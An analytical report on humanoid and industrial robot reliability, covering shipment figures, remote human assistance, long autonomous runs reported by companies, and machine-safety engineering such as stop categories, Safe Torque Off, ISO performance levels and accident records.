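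Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry committee counted over 40,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Small robots may account for much of the gap between that count and Counterpoint's. The Chinese maker UBTech says it sold 16,123 humanoids in that period, but only 921 were full-size, according to HK01's *2026年上半年人形機械人銷量TOP10 優必選出貨逾1.6萬台位居榜首* (2026). Counterpoint's total includes about a thousand from UBTech. Adding the 15,202 smaller ones would bring that total to about 37,000.

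Demand of this kind may not last. The prospectus of Unitree (宇树科技), *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), warns that if short-term demand such as robot rental cools, makers could be drawn into a price war. The company's revenue grew 68% in the first quarter of 2026, but its profit before one-off items fell by 53%. HSBC analysts quoted in Fortune (2026) think the surge in shipments is unlikely to continue over the next one to two years unless the robots' AI models improve significantly. If they are right, low prices can attract the first wave of buyers, but further demand will depend on the robots' ability.

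Shipments show that people will buy unreliable robots, which counts against the claim that robots spread only as far as people can trust them. But they are weak evidence that people will rely on those robots for work. Repeat orders from factories would be stronger evidence, and Nicolaus Radford, who runs the rival robot maker Persona AI, told Wessling that Unitree has yet to prove it can win repeat business.

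### Planning for failure

Some companies sell robots for real work before the robots are highly reliable. Oliver Ortlieb, Ultra's co-founder and technical chief, told a panel in New York in June 2026 that autonomy and hardware would take a long time to reach even 99.9% reliability. In his view, getting robots to work for customers means "building systems that let you recover gracefully when there are failures". One of Ultra's first robots lacked the equipment staff needed to operate its computer remotely, so the company depended on the customer for certain resets. Ultra now fits this equipment to every robot.

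Cheap fixes like this can help as much as a large gain in reliability. A robot that fails once an hour and takes 5 minutes to restart is available 92% of the time. Cutting the restart to 30 seconds raises availability to 99.2%, and so does making failures ten times rarer while restarts still take 5 minutes. Either change also cuts the helper's working time by nine-tenths. Ultra's engineers may find it much easier to speed up a restart than to remove nine failures out of ten.

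Robots already at work get human help in several ways. Vulcan calls a person in the rare cases when it cannot handle an item. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, with people controlling them remotely in many unusual situations. UBTech combined remote control with learned policies for factory tasks in the first half of 2026, according to *Выручка от гуманоидных роботов UBTech выросла на 1445%* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's results. UBTech's revenue from full-size humanoids and related services rose more than fifteenfold, to about $88 million, but the company as a whole lost money.

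Human help can also cost more than the robot saves. Chan describes a cleaning service in Beijing that sends a robot to fold clothes and change rubbish bags. A human cleaner comes with the robot, so the company still pays a cleaner while offering the customer a novelty.

Remote help looks cheaper, because one team can serve many sites. If 1,000 robots each need one minute of help an hour, an average of about 17 need it at any moment. If the robots' calls are independent, a team of 30 will have someone free about 99.9% of the time, so each helper can cover about 33 robots.

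But if a faulty software update stops all 1,000 robots at once, the same team needs 33 minutes to restart them. To restart them all in one minute, the company would need one helper for each robot. Waymo's backlog of requests during the San Francisco power cut shows that such delays happen in practice. A network failure is worse because it can disrupt the robots and cut them off from their helpers at the same time.

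Companies can reduce the danger by updating a few robots at a time and keeping someone on site who can restart them, but they cannot remove every common cause of failure. A robot that relies on remote help therefore needs to be able to wait safely without it.

### When quick recovery is enough

Faster recovery can substitute for less frequent failures when the failures do no lasting harm. If a helper and a stopped robot each cost $26 an hour, a five-minute stoppage costs about $4.30. Cutting the stoppage to 30 seconds saves 90% of that, the same as making failures ten times rarer. If each failure also breaks $20 worth of goods, the faster restart saves only 16% of the total cost, while making failures ten times rarer still saves 90%.

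A person or a machine also has to detect the failure. If Vulcan detects that it has failed to grasp a book, a person can still pick it up. But if a robot puts the book in the wrong compartment without detecting the error, the mistake may go undiscovered until a customer complains, and a fast restart does not help.

Quick recovery suits warehouse picking and towel folding, because a person can usually pick the item or fold the towel again. It suits cooking much less, because, as Epoch points out, timing makes cooking errors impossible to undo, and the worst ones are dangerous. It suits work close to people least, because restarting the robot cannot undo an injury.

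The disagreement between Epoch and Brooks matters most for housework. At 90% reliability, a robot doing twenty tasks a day would fail at two, and the owner would usually have to put them right. Owners might accept two badly folded shirts if the rest of the laundry was done, but they would not accept two broken glasses.

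## What robots already at work show

Most robots now at work are industrial, chiefly arms that weld, paint or move parts in factories. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the number in use rose 9% in 2025 to a record 5 million, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. The federation, a trade body, also counted humanoids for the first time. Companies sold only about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*, a Romanian news report. Buyers wanted many of these for collecting training data, and carmakers trying out humanoids usually have fewer than ten each.

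### Industrial arms

Manufacturers say their industrial arms rarely break down. Elite Robots (2026) claims a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 100,000 hours, which is also the top of the range that makers claimed in 2019. At that rate, a factory with 100 arms, each running 6,000 hours a year, would average about six breakdowns a year. The world's 5 million industrial robots would break down about 300,000 times a year at the same rate, so even machines this reliable would need many technicians to repair them.

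A robot arm's MTBF counts only breakdowns of the arm itself. An arm in perfect condition will still weld the wrong spot if the part in front of it is out of place, so factories take great care to position parts correctly. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a worker takes sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and loads them onto a fixture that holds them still for welding robots. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, an account by a humanoid maker, gives the placement tolerance as 5 millimetres. If a part is bent or missing, the worker can deal with it before the welding starts. The robots therefore encounter almost nothing unfamiliar. Physical Intelligence calls such workplaces "choreographed settings" and points out that even simple motions there take a lot of manual engineering.

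Fences also make robots easier to run safely. Most industrial robots are so large and fast that factories have to keep workers away from them, according to Associated Press' *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (2026). A robot arm behind a fence does not need to recognise people, as long as it stops when someone opens the gate.

Reliability does not explain where robot arms have spread, however. In 2025, installations rose 20% in China but fell 8% in Germany and 19% in Japan, although factories in all three countries can buy much the same arms. South Korea has 1,066 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, seven times the world average of 152, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). In Brazil, installations rose 38% because carmakers more than tripled their purchases.

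The federation expects labour shortages, the return of manufacturing to high-wage countries, better AI and easier programming to drive growth. It does not list reliability, perhaps because buyers of robot arms already take it for granted. Once a type of robot is reliable enough, the number a country buys seems to depend on the robot's cost, its abilities and local demand for what it makes.

### Warehouse robots

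Warehouse owners have applied the same approach to much larger areas. Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012 and deployed more than a million robots over the next 13 years, as Shelton told the Senate subcommittee. Kiva's robots carry shelves to workers across a floor closed to almost everyone else. Worldwide sales of professional service robots, which work outside manufacturing, rose 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

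The size of a fleet shows that its owner finds the robots worth having, but not how much help they need. If a million robots each needed one minute of help a day, about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts could provide it. If each robot needed one minute of help an hour for 20 hours a day, it would take about 42,000 people. Amazon hired another 1.4 million people while building up its fleet, so an outsider could not tell from its headcount which estimate was closer to the truth.

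Ultra's robots pack online orders in customers' warehouses, where the items, bags and boxes vary widely. Physical Intelligence (2026), whose model controls the robots, reports that one of them worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with Ultra's staff taking over remotely when it had trouble. If this figure is a share of the time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One person could then cover at most about 28 robots.

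Ultra says these robots earn revenue and that it is expanding towards hundreds of deployments. It is therefore selling robots that are well short of working unaided, which counts against the strict form of the reliability view. But the customer is buying packed orders, and Ultra's staff step in when the robots, at 96.4% reliability, fall short.

### Humanoids with jobs

Agility's Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer facilities, according to *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger* (Demaitre, 2026). The customers include Toyota's Canadian factories, the parts supplier Schaeffler and the online retailer Mercado Libre. In 2025, Digit robots moved more than 100,000 containers for the logistics company GXO.

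These are modest totals that a few robots could reach. Agility Robotics says that Digit 4, the current model, has worked at customers' sites for three years. Spread evenly over that time, 65,000 hours comes to about 1,800 a month, which five or six robots could work on two shifts. At one container a minute, a single robot could move GXO's 100,000 containers in about ten months of eight-hour shifts. The hours could soon accumulate much faster. Crowe reports that Agility, in its filing, envisages about 800 Digit 5 robots in 2027. At 330 hours a month each, they would work another 65,000 hours in about a week.

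Agility has announced the hours, but not how many robots worked them or how often those robots fell, broke down or needed help. Digit passed an independent evaluation against American industrial safety standards on one customer's production line. This is evidence that the installation was safe enough to use, but not that the robot rarely stopped. Every Digit at a customer's site has worked behind barriers, so the hours are little evidence of how it would behave around people.

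Jonathan Hurst, Agility's co-founder, told investors that the company had learned from these deployments that "safety is the biggest blocker to adoption". He is in a good position to know why customers hesitate, but he also has a commercial interest in this claim because Agility is about to sell a safer robot. Price may be as big an obstacle, because few customers have yet paid the full rate. Sankar found that Agility's revenue from all services in 2025 was about $213,000, enough to rent one Digit 5 for 25 months. Nearly two-thirds of the company's total sales were to related parties, mostly an investor that bought five robots.

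More encouragingly, GXO, one of the first companies to try Digit, plans to use it at two more sites, according to Gonzales (2026) in *Nvidia-Backed Agility Robotics Goes Public at $2.5B in Humanoid Robot Milestone*. GXO has seen Digit's failures first-hand, so if it pays a normal price for the additional robots, its decision will be better evidence of their usefulness than any number of hours worked.

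Figure has published more detail about its work for BMW. Its humanoids took over the job of loading sheet metal at Spartanburg, where two of them ran for a total of 1,250 hours during an 11-month pilot, as Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports. They loaded more than 90,000 parts for more than 30,000 cars. Figure set three targets:

- complete each cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading
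- load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles
- need no person to pause or reset the robot during a shift.

Figure did not publish the robots' results against any of these targets, but its totals allow a rough check of the first, cycle time. At three parts per cycle, the robots completed about 30,000 cycles, averaging about 150 seconds of running time each. The robots may have been slower than the target, or the total running time may include tests and time spent waiting for the line.

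The other two targets are harder to meet together than they look. A ten-hour shift averaged about 240 cycles, so a robot that just met the 99% target would load about two fixtures wrongly per shift. To work without help, it would have to notice and correct these mistakes itself.

The forearm broke most often. Its three joints and their electronics are packed into a small space that is hard to keep cool. A circuit board in the forearm relayed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. For its next model, Figure removed this board and the cables that flexed as the wrist moved, and connected the motor controllers directly to the computer. Figure calls hardware failures "minimal" but gives no number. Even two forearm failures would mean one every 625 hours, compared with the 100,000 hours that Elite Robots claims for a whole arm.

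The pilot had ended by November 2025. Figure said it ended because the company was retiring this generation of robots after releasing the next one, Figure 03. That doesn't show whether BMW would have paid to keep them. Agility may have retired some robots early too. In 2025 it wrote off $2.8 million of equipment, mostly robots at customers' sites, and Sankar suspects that older Digits were retired before the end of their assumed five-year life. When makers replace their models this quickly, no model runs long enough to show how it wears out.

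### Long runs by learned policies

Robots that use learned policies have often struggled to keep working for hours. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) explains that a small mistake, such as a missed grasp, leaves the robot in a situation slightly unlike its training data, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake. In the company's remedy, people first demonstrate the task, then take over by remote control whenever the robot goes wrong, so that it can learn to recover from its own mistakes. The robot then practises alone and learns from the results. On some tasks this at least halved the failure rate.

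Several companies have since reported long runs. The table includes Physical Intelligence's results, a test by Dyna that SiliconANGLE (2025) describes, and one by the startup Generalist AI that The Robot Report covers. Heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* describes Figure's run, and a Chinese news report, *机器人连续6天工厂作业直播，作业成功率达99.99%！* (何, 2026), describes AgiBot's.

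| Task | Setting | Length of run | Success rate | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding napkins (Dyna) | Company's own test | 24 hours, over 700 napkins | Over 99.4% | None |
| Making espresso (Physical Intelligence) | Company demonstration | 18 hours | Over 90% at each stage | None reported |
| Folding laundry (Physical Intelligence) | Home and clothes new to the robot | 50 items over several hours | Not stated | None reported |
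| Packing blocks (Generalist) | Company's own test | Over 1,800 in a row | 99% on average across six tasks | None |
| Turning parcels barcode-down (Figure) | Company's own building | 200 hours, 249,560 parcels | Not published | No remote control |
| Inspecting electronics (AgiBot) | Working production line | Over 64 hours in six days, 17,625 pieces | 99.99% | Not stated |

A robot can work without help and still make mistakes. At a 99.4% success rate, Dyna's robot would have folded about four of its 700 napkins badly. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said there were no failures in 200 hours, but the robots sometimes dropped parcels or put them down wrongly. Ayanna Howard, a roboticist at Ohio State University, saw barcodes facing the wrong way and a parcel knocked off the belt, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. If the robots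 mishandled one parcel in a thousand, they would have made about 250 mistakes.

Figure's robots also had an easier job than they would have in a real sorting centre. The belt kept returning the same parcels to them, as techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* explains. Each battery lasted about four hours, so the robots took turns. Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* adds that a stuck robot could reset itself, and that another could replace it if it needed maintenance. The 200 hours therefore measure the availability of a team, not the reliability of one robot. A customer might be happy with that, but would have to pay for three robots to do one person's job.

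In a ten-hour contest, a Figure robot handled 12,732 parcels, nearly as many as the 12,924 handled by an intern. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that Dyna's robot was slower, folding napkins at 60% of human speed. Dyna has since put robots into hotels and laundries, where they run for up to 16 hours a day, according to heise online.

Generalist's unbroken runs are more informative than its average success rate. Its robot folded 86 T-shirts in a row and packed 1,800 blocks in a row. A robot with a 99% chance of success at each attempt would have a 42% chance of completing the first run, but only about a one in 70 million chance of completing the second. It would need to succeed about 99.96% of the time to have an even chance of packing that many blocks in a row. Either the robot is far more reliable with blocks than with shirts, or it made mistakes with the blocks and corrected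 them. Generalist's researchers acknowledge that success rates on some complex tasks did not reach 99%, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

AgiBot's result is the most impressive because the robots were on a working production line and, with a success rate of 99.99%, failed on only one or two of 17,625 pieces. That rate would exceed Brooks's standard of 99.9%. But 何 does not mention whether people helped, and a production line supplies the robot with much the same pieces all day.

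Weave Robotics uses Physical Intelligence's model to fold customers' varied laundry at a San Francisco laundromat, with help from remote staff. The robot worked by itself 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), so people would control it for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour day. Adding data from Weave's own robots to the model's early training halved interventions, so much of the remaining trouble probably came from clothes or situations unfamiliar to the model.

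These companies chose which runs to publish, and each decided what to count. Their results would be easier to compare if they all used the hour-long test in *Habilis-β*, which has fixed rules for counting interventions.

### Reliability, ability and price

The robots that need the least help are mostly those whose owners control what they encounter. Car factories use fixtures and fences, and Amazon uses closed floors. Ultra and Weave cannot choose what their customers order or wear, so they employ people to step in when the robots need help. Physical Intelligence's run of 50 garments in an unfamiliar home is a partial exception, but it is too short to show how often an owner would have to help over a year.

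This pattern fits the view that reliability limits the spread of robots, but it fits the rival views almost as well. A fixture that holds a car door in place makes the welding robot more reliable, but it also means the robot does not need to find the door, so a simpler and cheaper robot will do. Arms may have spread because they are reliable, because their jobs demand little ability, or because they are good value, and it is impossible to tell from the sales figures which mattered most. Arms have also been on sale for more than sixty years, so humanoids would be far behind in sales even if they were just as good.

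Digit works behind barriers, does only a few jobs and costs about as much per hour as a person, even when it runs two shifts. Any one of these could explain why it is used at only nine sites.

To separate the causes, someone would have to change one at a time. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that South Korea has approved a trial in which 20 humanoids will share factory space with people, exempt from the usual rules on barriers. If the factories find many more uses for the same robots, barriers were a large part of the problem. Ultra could run another test by keeping its prices fixed as its software improves and publishing the interventions and renewals at each site. If customers whose robots need less help order more robots, reliability matters even when someone else provides the help.

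In November 2026, AgiBot put six of its G2 robots, the model it had used on the production line, into a working convenience store in Shanghai for 24 hours. They completed 1,730 tasks, including 683 greetings, 369 fetches and deliveries, and 147 coffees. People tested them by putting obstacles in their way and shaking a container while a robot tried to take food from it. TechSpot notes that the company did not disclose how much human help the robots had.

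Four of the six robots passed. The shelf robot failed because it checked and restocked the shelves too little to keep up with sales, which is more a lack of ability than a breakdown. The cleaning robot failed when it came across a full rubbish bin during the night, left its route and went out of the shop. If it had stopped beside the bin, it would still have failed to clean the shop, but it would have been much easier to find.

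## The view that a robot should stop and cut its power

Engineers trained in machine safety would have wanted the cleaning robot in Shanghai to stop as soon as anything was in doubt. They reason that a machine without energy can do little harm. Cutting the power also works whatever the cause of the trouble, so nobody has to diagnose it first.

Werner, Zilligen and colleagues (2019) describe cutting the energy supply to the motors as the simplest way to prevent movement while someone reaches into a danger zone. Their guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters*, assumes in all its example circuits that the machine is safe without power.

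Even in this tradition, safer design comes before a stop. Under ISO 12100, designers should first remove hazards from the machine itself, for instance by making an arm too weak to crush a hand. They then add safeguards such as fences and stops, and rely on warnings only for the risk that remains.

### How one stop works

Suppose a worker walks into a robot arm's cell and breaks a light beam across the entrance. The beam's sensor has two separate outputs, which each supply 24 volts while light reaches the sensor and drop to zero when the worker blocks it. An emergency-stop button has the same effect through two electrical contacts, which open when someone presses it. The button stays down until someone releases it.

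Both signals go to the safety controller, a separate, certified computer that can stop the robot whatever its main software does. It typically contains two processors that check the signals independently and compare their results. The controller stops the robot if either processor detects the loss of a signal. It also stops the robot if the results differ, because one must be wrong and the controller cannot determine which.

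The controller stops the robot by activating Safe Torque Off, a function in each motor's drive that reliably prevents the motor from producing torque. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety concept* describes a design in which the controller activates the function by switching off a 24-volt signal to the drive.

The motor turns only if the drive feeds it current in a precisely timed pattern, which creates a rotating magnetic field. Six transistors produce this pattern by switching on and off in response to pulses from a microprocessor. Safe Torque Off blocks the pulses before they reach the transistors, so the motor gets no useful current even if the microprocessor keeps sending them. A random fault is extremely unlikely to recreate the pattern. Werner and colleagues found that a transistor stuck on typically blows a fuse, and that certain pairs of simultaneous faults could jerk the motor by at most half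 a turn.

Some drives block the pulses in two independent ways. Three of the transistors connect the motor to the positive side of the supply and three to the negative side. Current must pass through both groups to power the motor, so blocking the pulses to either group cuts the motor's power.

A motor without torque can still coast, and a raised arm can fall. Many robot arms therefore have spring-loaded brakes, like those on a lift, that grip when the controller cuts the current to the brakes.

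### Broken wires and frozen software

Safety circuits let a robot run only while a voltage is present. Pressing the emergency-stop button removes the voltage and stops the robot, and so does a broken wire, a loose plug or a power failure. This design causes an occasional needless stop. But if the button instead had to send a signal to stop the robot, a broken wire would disable it, and nobody would find out until an emergency.

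This does not cover every fault. If something crushes a cable, the signal wire may touch another live wire and stay at 24 volts after the button opens its contact. The second channel can still stop the robot if it has not failed too.

Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average. If nobody tests the channels for a year, there is about a 0.7% chance that both will have failed by the end, or roughly 800 double failures per billion hours. If the robot tests both channels every day and stays off when it finds a fault, the rate falls to about 2 per billion hours.

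If 2% of failures disabled both channels at once, perhaps because the control cabinet overheated, such failures would occur twice per 10 million hours. That is more than 80 times as often as both channels would fail by coincidence with daily testing. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) explains how the standard ISO 13849-1 deals with such common causes. Designs earn points for eight kinds of countermeasure, and a two-channel design needs at least 65 out of 100.

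Software can also freeze while its last output stays on. To guard against this, engineers use a watchdog timer, an independent clock that the program must reset regularly, say every 10 milliseconds. If the program misses a reset, the timer runs out and removes the permission to run. A simple watchdog cannot detect a program that resets the timer on schedule while calculating the wrong speed, which is one reason to use two processors that compare results.

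### Restarting

OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace-safety agency, describes an accident in which a worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled that the robot could resume its program, and the robot struck the worker. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safe Torque Off function* similarly warns that, with some settings, a motor may start by itself as soon as the 24-volt signal returns.

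Restarting after an emergency stop takes a deliberate human act. According to Werner and colleagues, releasing the stop button must not set the machine moving. A person must release the button where it was pressed, so that they can check that the danger zone is clear, and then give a separate command to start.

A robot may restart by itself after some automatic stops, but only if its sensors can confirm that nobody is in the danger zone. A single beam across the entrance cannot confirm this, because it detects a person walking through but not one who is already inside. A scanner that covers the whole floor may be able to confirm it.

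### Three ways to stop

The standard for machines' electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories.

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once, and the motors coast unless brakes stop them | A motor must not start while someone clears a jam |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine under power, and then the power goes off | A heavy spinning drum must stop quickly |
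| 2 | The motors brake the machine, and the power stays on | A worker measures a part without losing the machine's exact position |

Cutting the power at once is not always the fastest way to stop a machine. Werner and colleagues give the example of a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tonnes and could break loose if it becomes unbalanced. The drum would take too long to stop if it were left to coast, so the motor has to brake it.

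A category 1 stop relies on the drive, which may be the part that has failed. A faulty drive could even speed the drum up. Some drives wait for a fixed time before cutting the power and would not detect this. Others monitor the speed throughout and cut the power as soon as the drum fails to slow as planned, which limits the harm a faulty drive can do.

After a category 2 stop, the motor holds its position while the safety system monitors it for movement. If the motor moves too far, Safe Torque Off activates. Holding position lets work resume quickly, but the motors still have power, so an emergency stop may use only category 0 or 1. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the emergency stop on Agility's Digit is category 1 because the robot needs power to come to rest without falling over.

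Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have both an emergency stop and an independent protective stop. A person triggers an emergency stop, while a safeguard such as a light beam or a gate switch triggers a protective stop. The emergency stop has to work in every operating mode and override all other functions. But it is a poor substitute for other safeguards, because someone has to notice the danger and reach the button. If that takes two seconds, an arm moving at 1 metre per second will travel 2 metres before it begins to stop.

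### How rarely a stop may fail

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by how often they fail dangerously. The last column below converts the highest rate allowed at each performance level into years of continuous running.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 years |
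| c | 1 in 1 million to 3 in 1 million | 38 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 114 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 years |

A dangerous failure means the stop would not work if someone needed it. It leads to an injury only if a person gets in the robot's way before anyone discovers the fault. If the world's 5 million industrial robots each ran 6,000 hours a year and their protective stops barely met level d, about 30,000 of those stops would fail dangerously each year.

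Designers choose the level by asking how badly the hazard could hurt someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. They must then reach it with suitable parts, regular tests and, for the higher levels, a second channel. Werner and colleagues note that a stop that relies on a single path through the drive's microprocessor can reach level b at most. If a two-channel drive cannot test itself without interrupting work, a yearly test may be enough for level d, but level e requires one every three months or every day, depending on the design.

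The level applies to the whole chain from sensor to motor. Brandt (2023), in *The dual aspects of robot safety*, points out that a robot may need a failure rate well below the limit to leave room for failures in external equipment. Suppose a scanner fails dangerously 3 times per 10 million hours, the safety controller once and the robot's drives 5 times. The total is 9, just inside level d. If the scanner failed 5 times, the total would be 11 and the chain would drop to level c.

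These rates cover random hardware failures but not design errors, many of which are in software, so the standard also sets rules for how engineers must write and check safety software. A performance level does not show whether the right events will trigger the stop. Even a level e stop would not have halted the cleaning robot in Shanghai unless its designers had set it to trigger when the bin was full or the robot left its route.

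### How far away to detect a person

A stop also takes time, during which a person may keep walking. The usual formula for the minimum distance between the hazard and the point of detection is:

S = K × T + C

K is the person's approach speed, T is the total stopping time and C is an allowance for how far they can reach past the sensor before it detects them. Suppose the sensor takes 0.1 seconds to respond, the safety controller 0.05 seconds and the robot arm 0.35 seconds to brake, for a total of 0.5 seconds. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time. With an allowance of 0.85 metres for the person's outstretched arm, the sensor must detect them at least 1.65 metres from the hazard.

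If the robot arm coasted for a second instead of braking, the person would cover 1.84 metres, and the required distance would grow to 2.69 metres. The formula is also based on walking speed. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres in half a second, nearly twice the distance in the formula before the allowance is added. A fence gives better protection against someone running.

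### Working without a fence

Keeping people this far away takes up floor space, and a robot that stops whenever someone passes gets little done. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops only if they come closer still. A slower arm stops sooner and over a shorter distance. If the arm above were moving towards the person at 1 metre per second, the two would close a gap of about 1.1 metres before it stopped. At a quarter of that speed, with equally hard braking, they would close about 0.4 metres. OSHA adds that if safety depends on a low speed, a safety function must check that the robot keeps to it.

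With power and force limiting, the robot may touch people but not hard enough to injure them. Some robots are too weak or slow to injure anyone, while others have sensors in their joints that detect contact and trigger a stop. The energy of a collision grows with the square of the robot's speed, so an arm with 20 kilograms of moving mass carries 10 joules at 1 metre per second but only about 0.6 joules at a quarter of that speed. Robots that rely on force limiting therefore usually run much more slowly, and carry less, than they could. Many cells combine the two methods, with the robot working fast when nobody is near and slowing to a safe contact speed when someone comes close.

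The danger also depends on the tool and the surroundings. An arm that moves gently can still cut someone if it is holding a knife, and a push that would be harmless in open space can injure a hand trapped against a table. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the limits therefore differ between clamping a body part and pushing one that can move away. They cover both total force and pressure, which matters most for sharp edges.

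These limits used to be in a separate technical specification. In 2025 they became part of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, in its first major revision since 2011. The old edition required level d for all safety functions. The new one sets a default for each function, which designers can change after a more thorough risk assessment. The default is d for a protective stop but c for an emergency stop, perhaps because workers rely on the protective stop every time they enter the cell.

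The new edition also creates a class of very weak robots, for which level b is usually enough. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists a test for measuring these robots' force and new cybersecurity requirements among the main changes. Nelson Shea (2025) writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the standard now requires a robot to have more than 20 safety functions, up from a few. She led the committee that revised it and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. She expects the 2011 edition to lapse in spring 2027, and every manufacturer has gaps to close before then. The new edition became a harmonised standard in the European Union in September 2026, so regulators there presume that a robot built to it meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers.

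### What accident records show

Most recorded robot injuries happen during work other than routine production. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, analysed 369 injuries in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. About 43% occurred during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The other 46% occurred during abnormal tasks while the robot was in operation, such as removing debris without stopping the robot properly.

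The researchers had no figures for how long people spent on each kind of work, so these percentages understate the danger of maintenance if it takes up little of the time. If maintenance and installation, which accounted for 54% of the injuries, made up 10% of the hours that people spent near robots, an hour of this work would be about ten times as dangerous as an hour of other work.

The robot caught or crushed the worker in 52% of cases and hit them in another 36%. Hands and fingers were injured most often. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* reports a similar pattern in American records, where severe finger injuries, including amputations, are common around stationary robots.

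This is good evidence for cutting the power before anyone goes in, and for making it hard to restore by accident. In another of OSHA's cases, a worker accidentally switched on a robot that a colleague was servicing, and the arm struck the colleague's hand. A padlock on the power switch would have prevented this if the colleague had held the only key. Locking the main switch off also protects against electric shock, which Safe Torque Off does not, because it can leave the motor's terminals at a dangerous voltage.

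Some jobs, such as teaching the robot a new movement, require power. During these jobs, the worker holds a three-position enabling switch, and the robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing hard, as a frightened person might. The robot also moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second.

Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 injuries to unsafe behaviour, most often entering a dangerous place. But they also link this behaviour to heavy workloads and tight deadlines, which are matters for employers as much as for workers. The records include only accidents that happened, so they cannot show how many injuries stops have prevented.

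### Dropped loads and trapped people

Cutting the power can create a hazard if the motor is holding up a load. A freely falling load drops about 5 centimetres in 0.1 seconds and 20 centimetres in 0.2 seconds, when it is moving at about 2 metres per second. Even a good brake may therefore engage too late to protect a hand just below the load. A category 1 stop avoids this if the motor holds the load until the brake has gripped, but in a power failure only the brake can stop the load.

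Brakes wear out, so a robot can test its brake by pushing against it with the motor while the arm is still. But DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, warns that passing this test does not prove that the brake can stop a moving load in an emergency. Designers can add a second brake or a counterweight, and can use a gripper that springs hold closed without power. These measures cost money and add weight, but they usually make cutting the power safe for a fixed arm.

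Someone the robot has already trapped is harder to help, because cutting the power stops the robot from pressing harder but does not free the person. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes how a die-casting operator with 15 years' experience died in 1984 when he became trapped between the back of a robot and a steel safety bar. An early edition of the emergency-stop standard, ISO (1996), required that an emergency stop not interfere with any means of freeing trapped people.

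On many arms, rescuers can release the brakes by hand and push the joints apart. They have to support the arm first, because it may sag onto the person when the brakes open. It is better to prevent the trap by limiting the robot's force or leaving enough space around it. In a similar accident, a robot pinned a worker against a post. The possible causes OSHA lists include the badly placed post and fencing that let the worker in without stopping the robot.

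### Needless stops

Stopping whenever there is doubt may also make people less safe in the long run. Brandt, who like Nelson Shea works for Universal Robots, compares two robots that differ only in how much force it takes to stop them. If both stop before they can hurt anyone, the more sensitive one is no safer. But a loose cable or a light touch will stop it more often, and annoyed workers may bypass or disable the safety function.

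Bypassing a protective stop can put it out of action for more time than its own failures do. Suppose a stop fails dangerously once in a million hours and the factory tests it once a year. On average, those failures will leave it out of action about 0.4% of the time. If workers bypass it on one shift in a hundred, it is out of action for another 1%. They are also most likely to bypass it when they most need its protection, because they have to reach into the machine to clear a jam.

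Defenders of this view can reply that the fault lies with badly designed stops. Engineers can make a robot slow down before it stops, and make it only as sensitive as it must be to prevent injury. They can also shorten the interruptions. If a robot stops 30 times a shift and each restart takes 2 minutes, the factory loses an hour. With category 2 stops that end automatically 5 seconds after the person leaves, it loses two and a half minutes, and workers have much less reason to interfere. ISO 10218 now also requires a normal stop for occasions such as the end of a shift, partly so that workers do not use the emergency stop for everyday purposes.

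These remedies work best when the robot can detect that the reason for stopping has gone. A floor scanner can detect that a person has left the cell, for example, but a robot that stops because it does not recognise an object in front of it may have to wait for someone to check the object.

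## The view that a robot must first reach a stable position

A robot arm can be left without power until help arrives, but a dynamically stable robot would fall over, because it stays upright only by constantly using power to balance. Many engineers who work on such robots therefore argue that an emergency stop should move the robot into a stable position under control before cutting the power.

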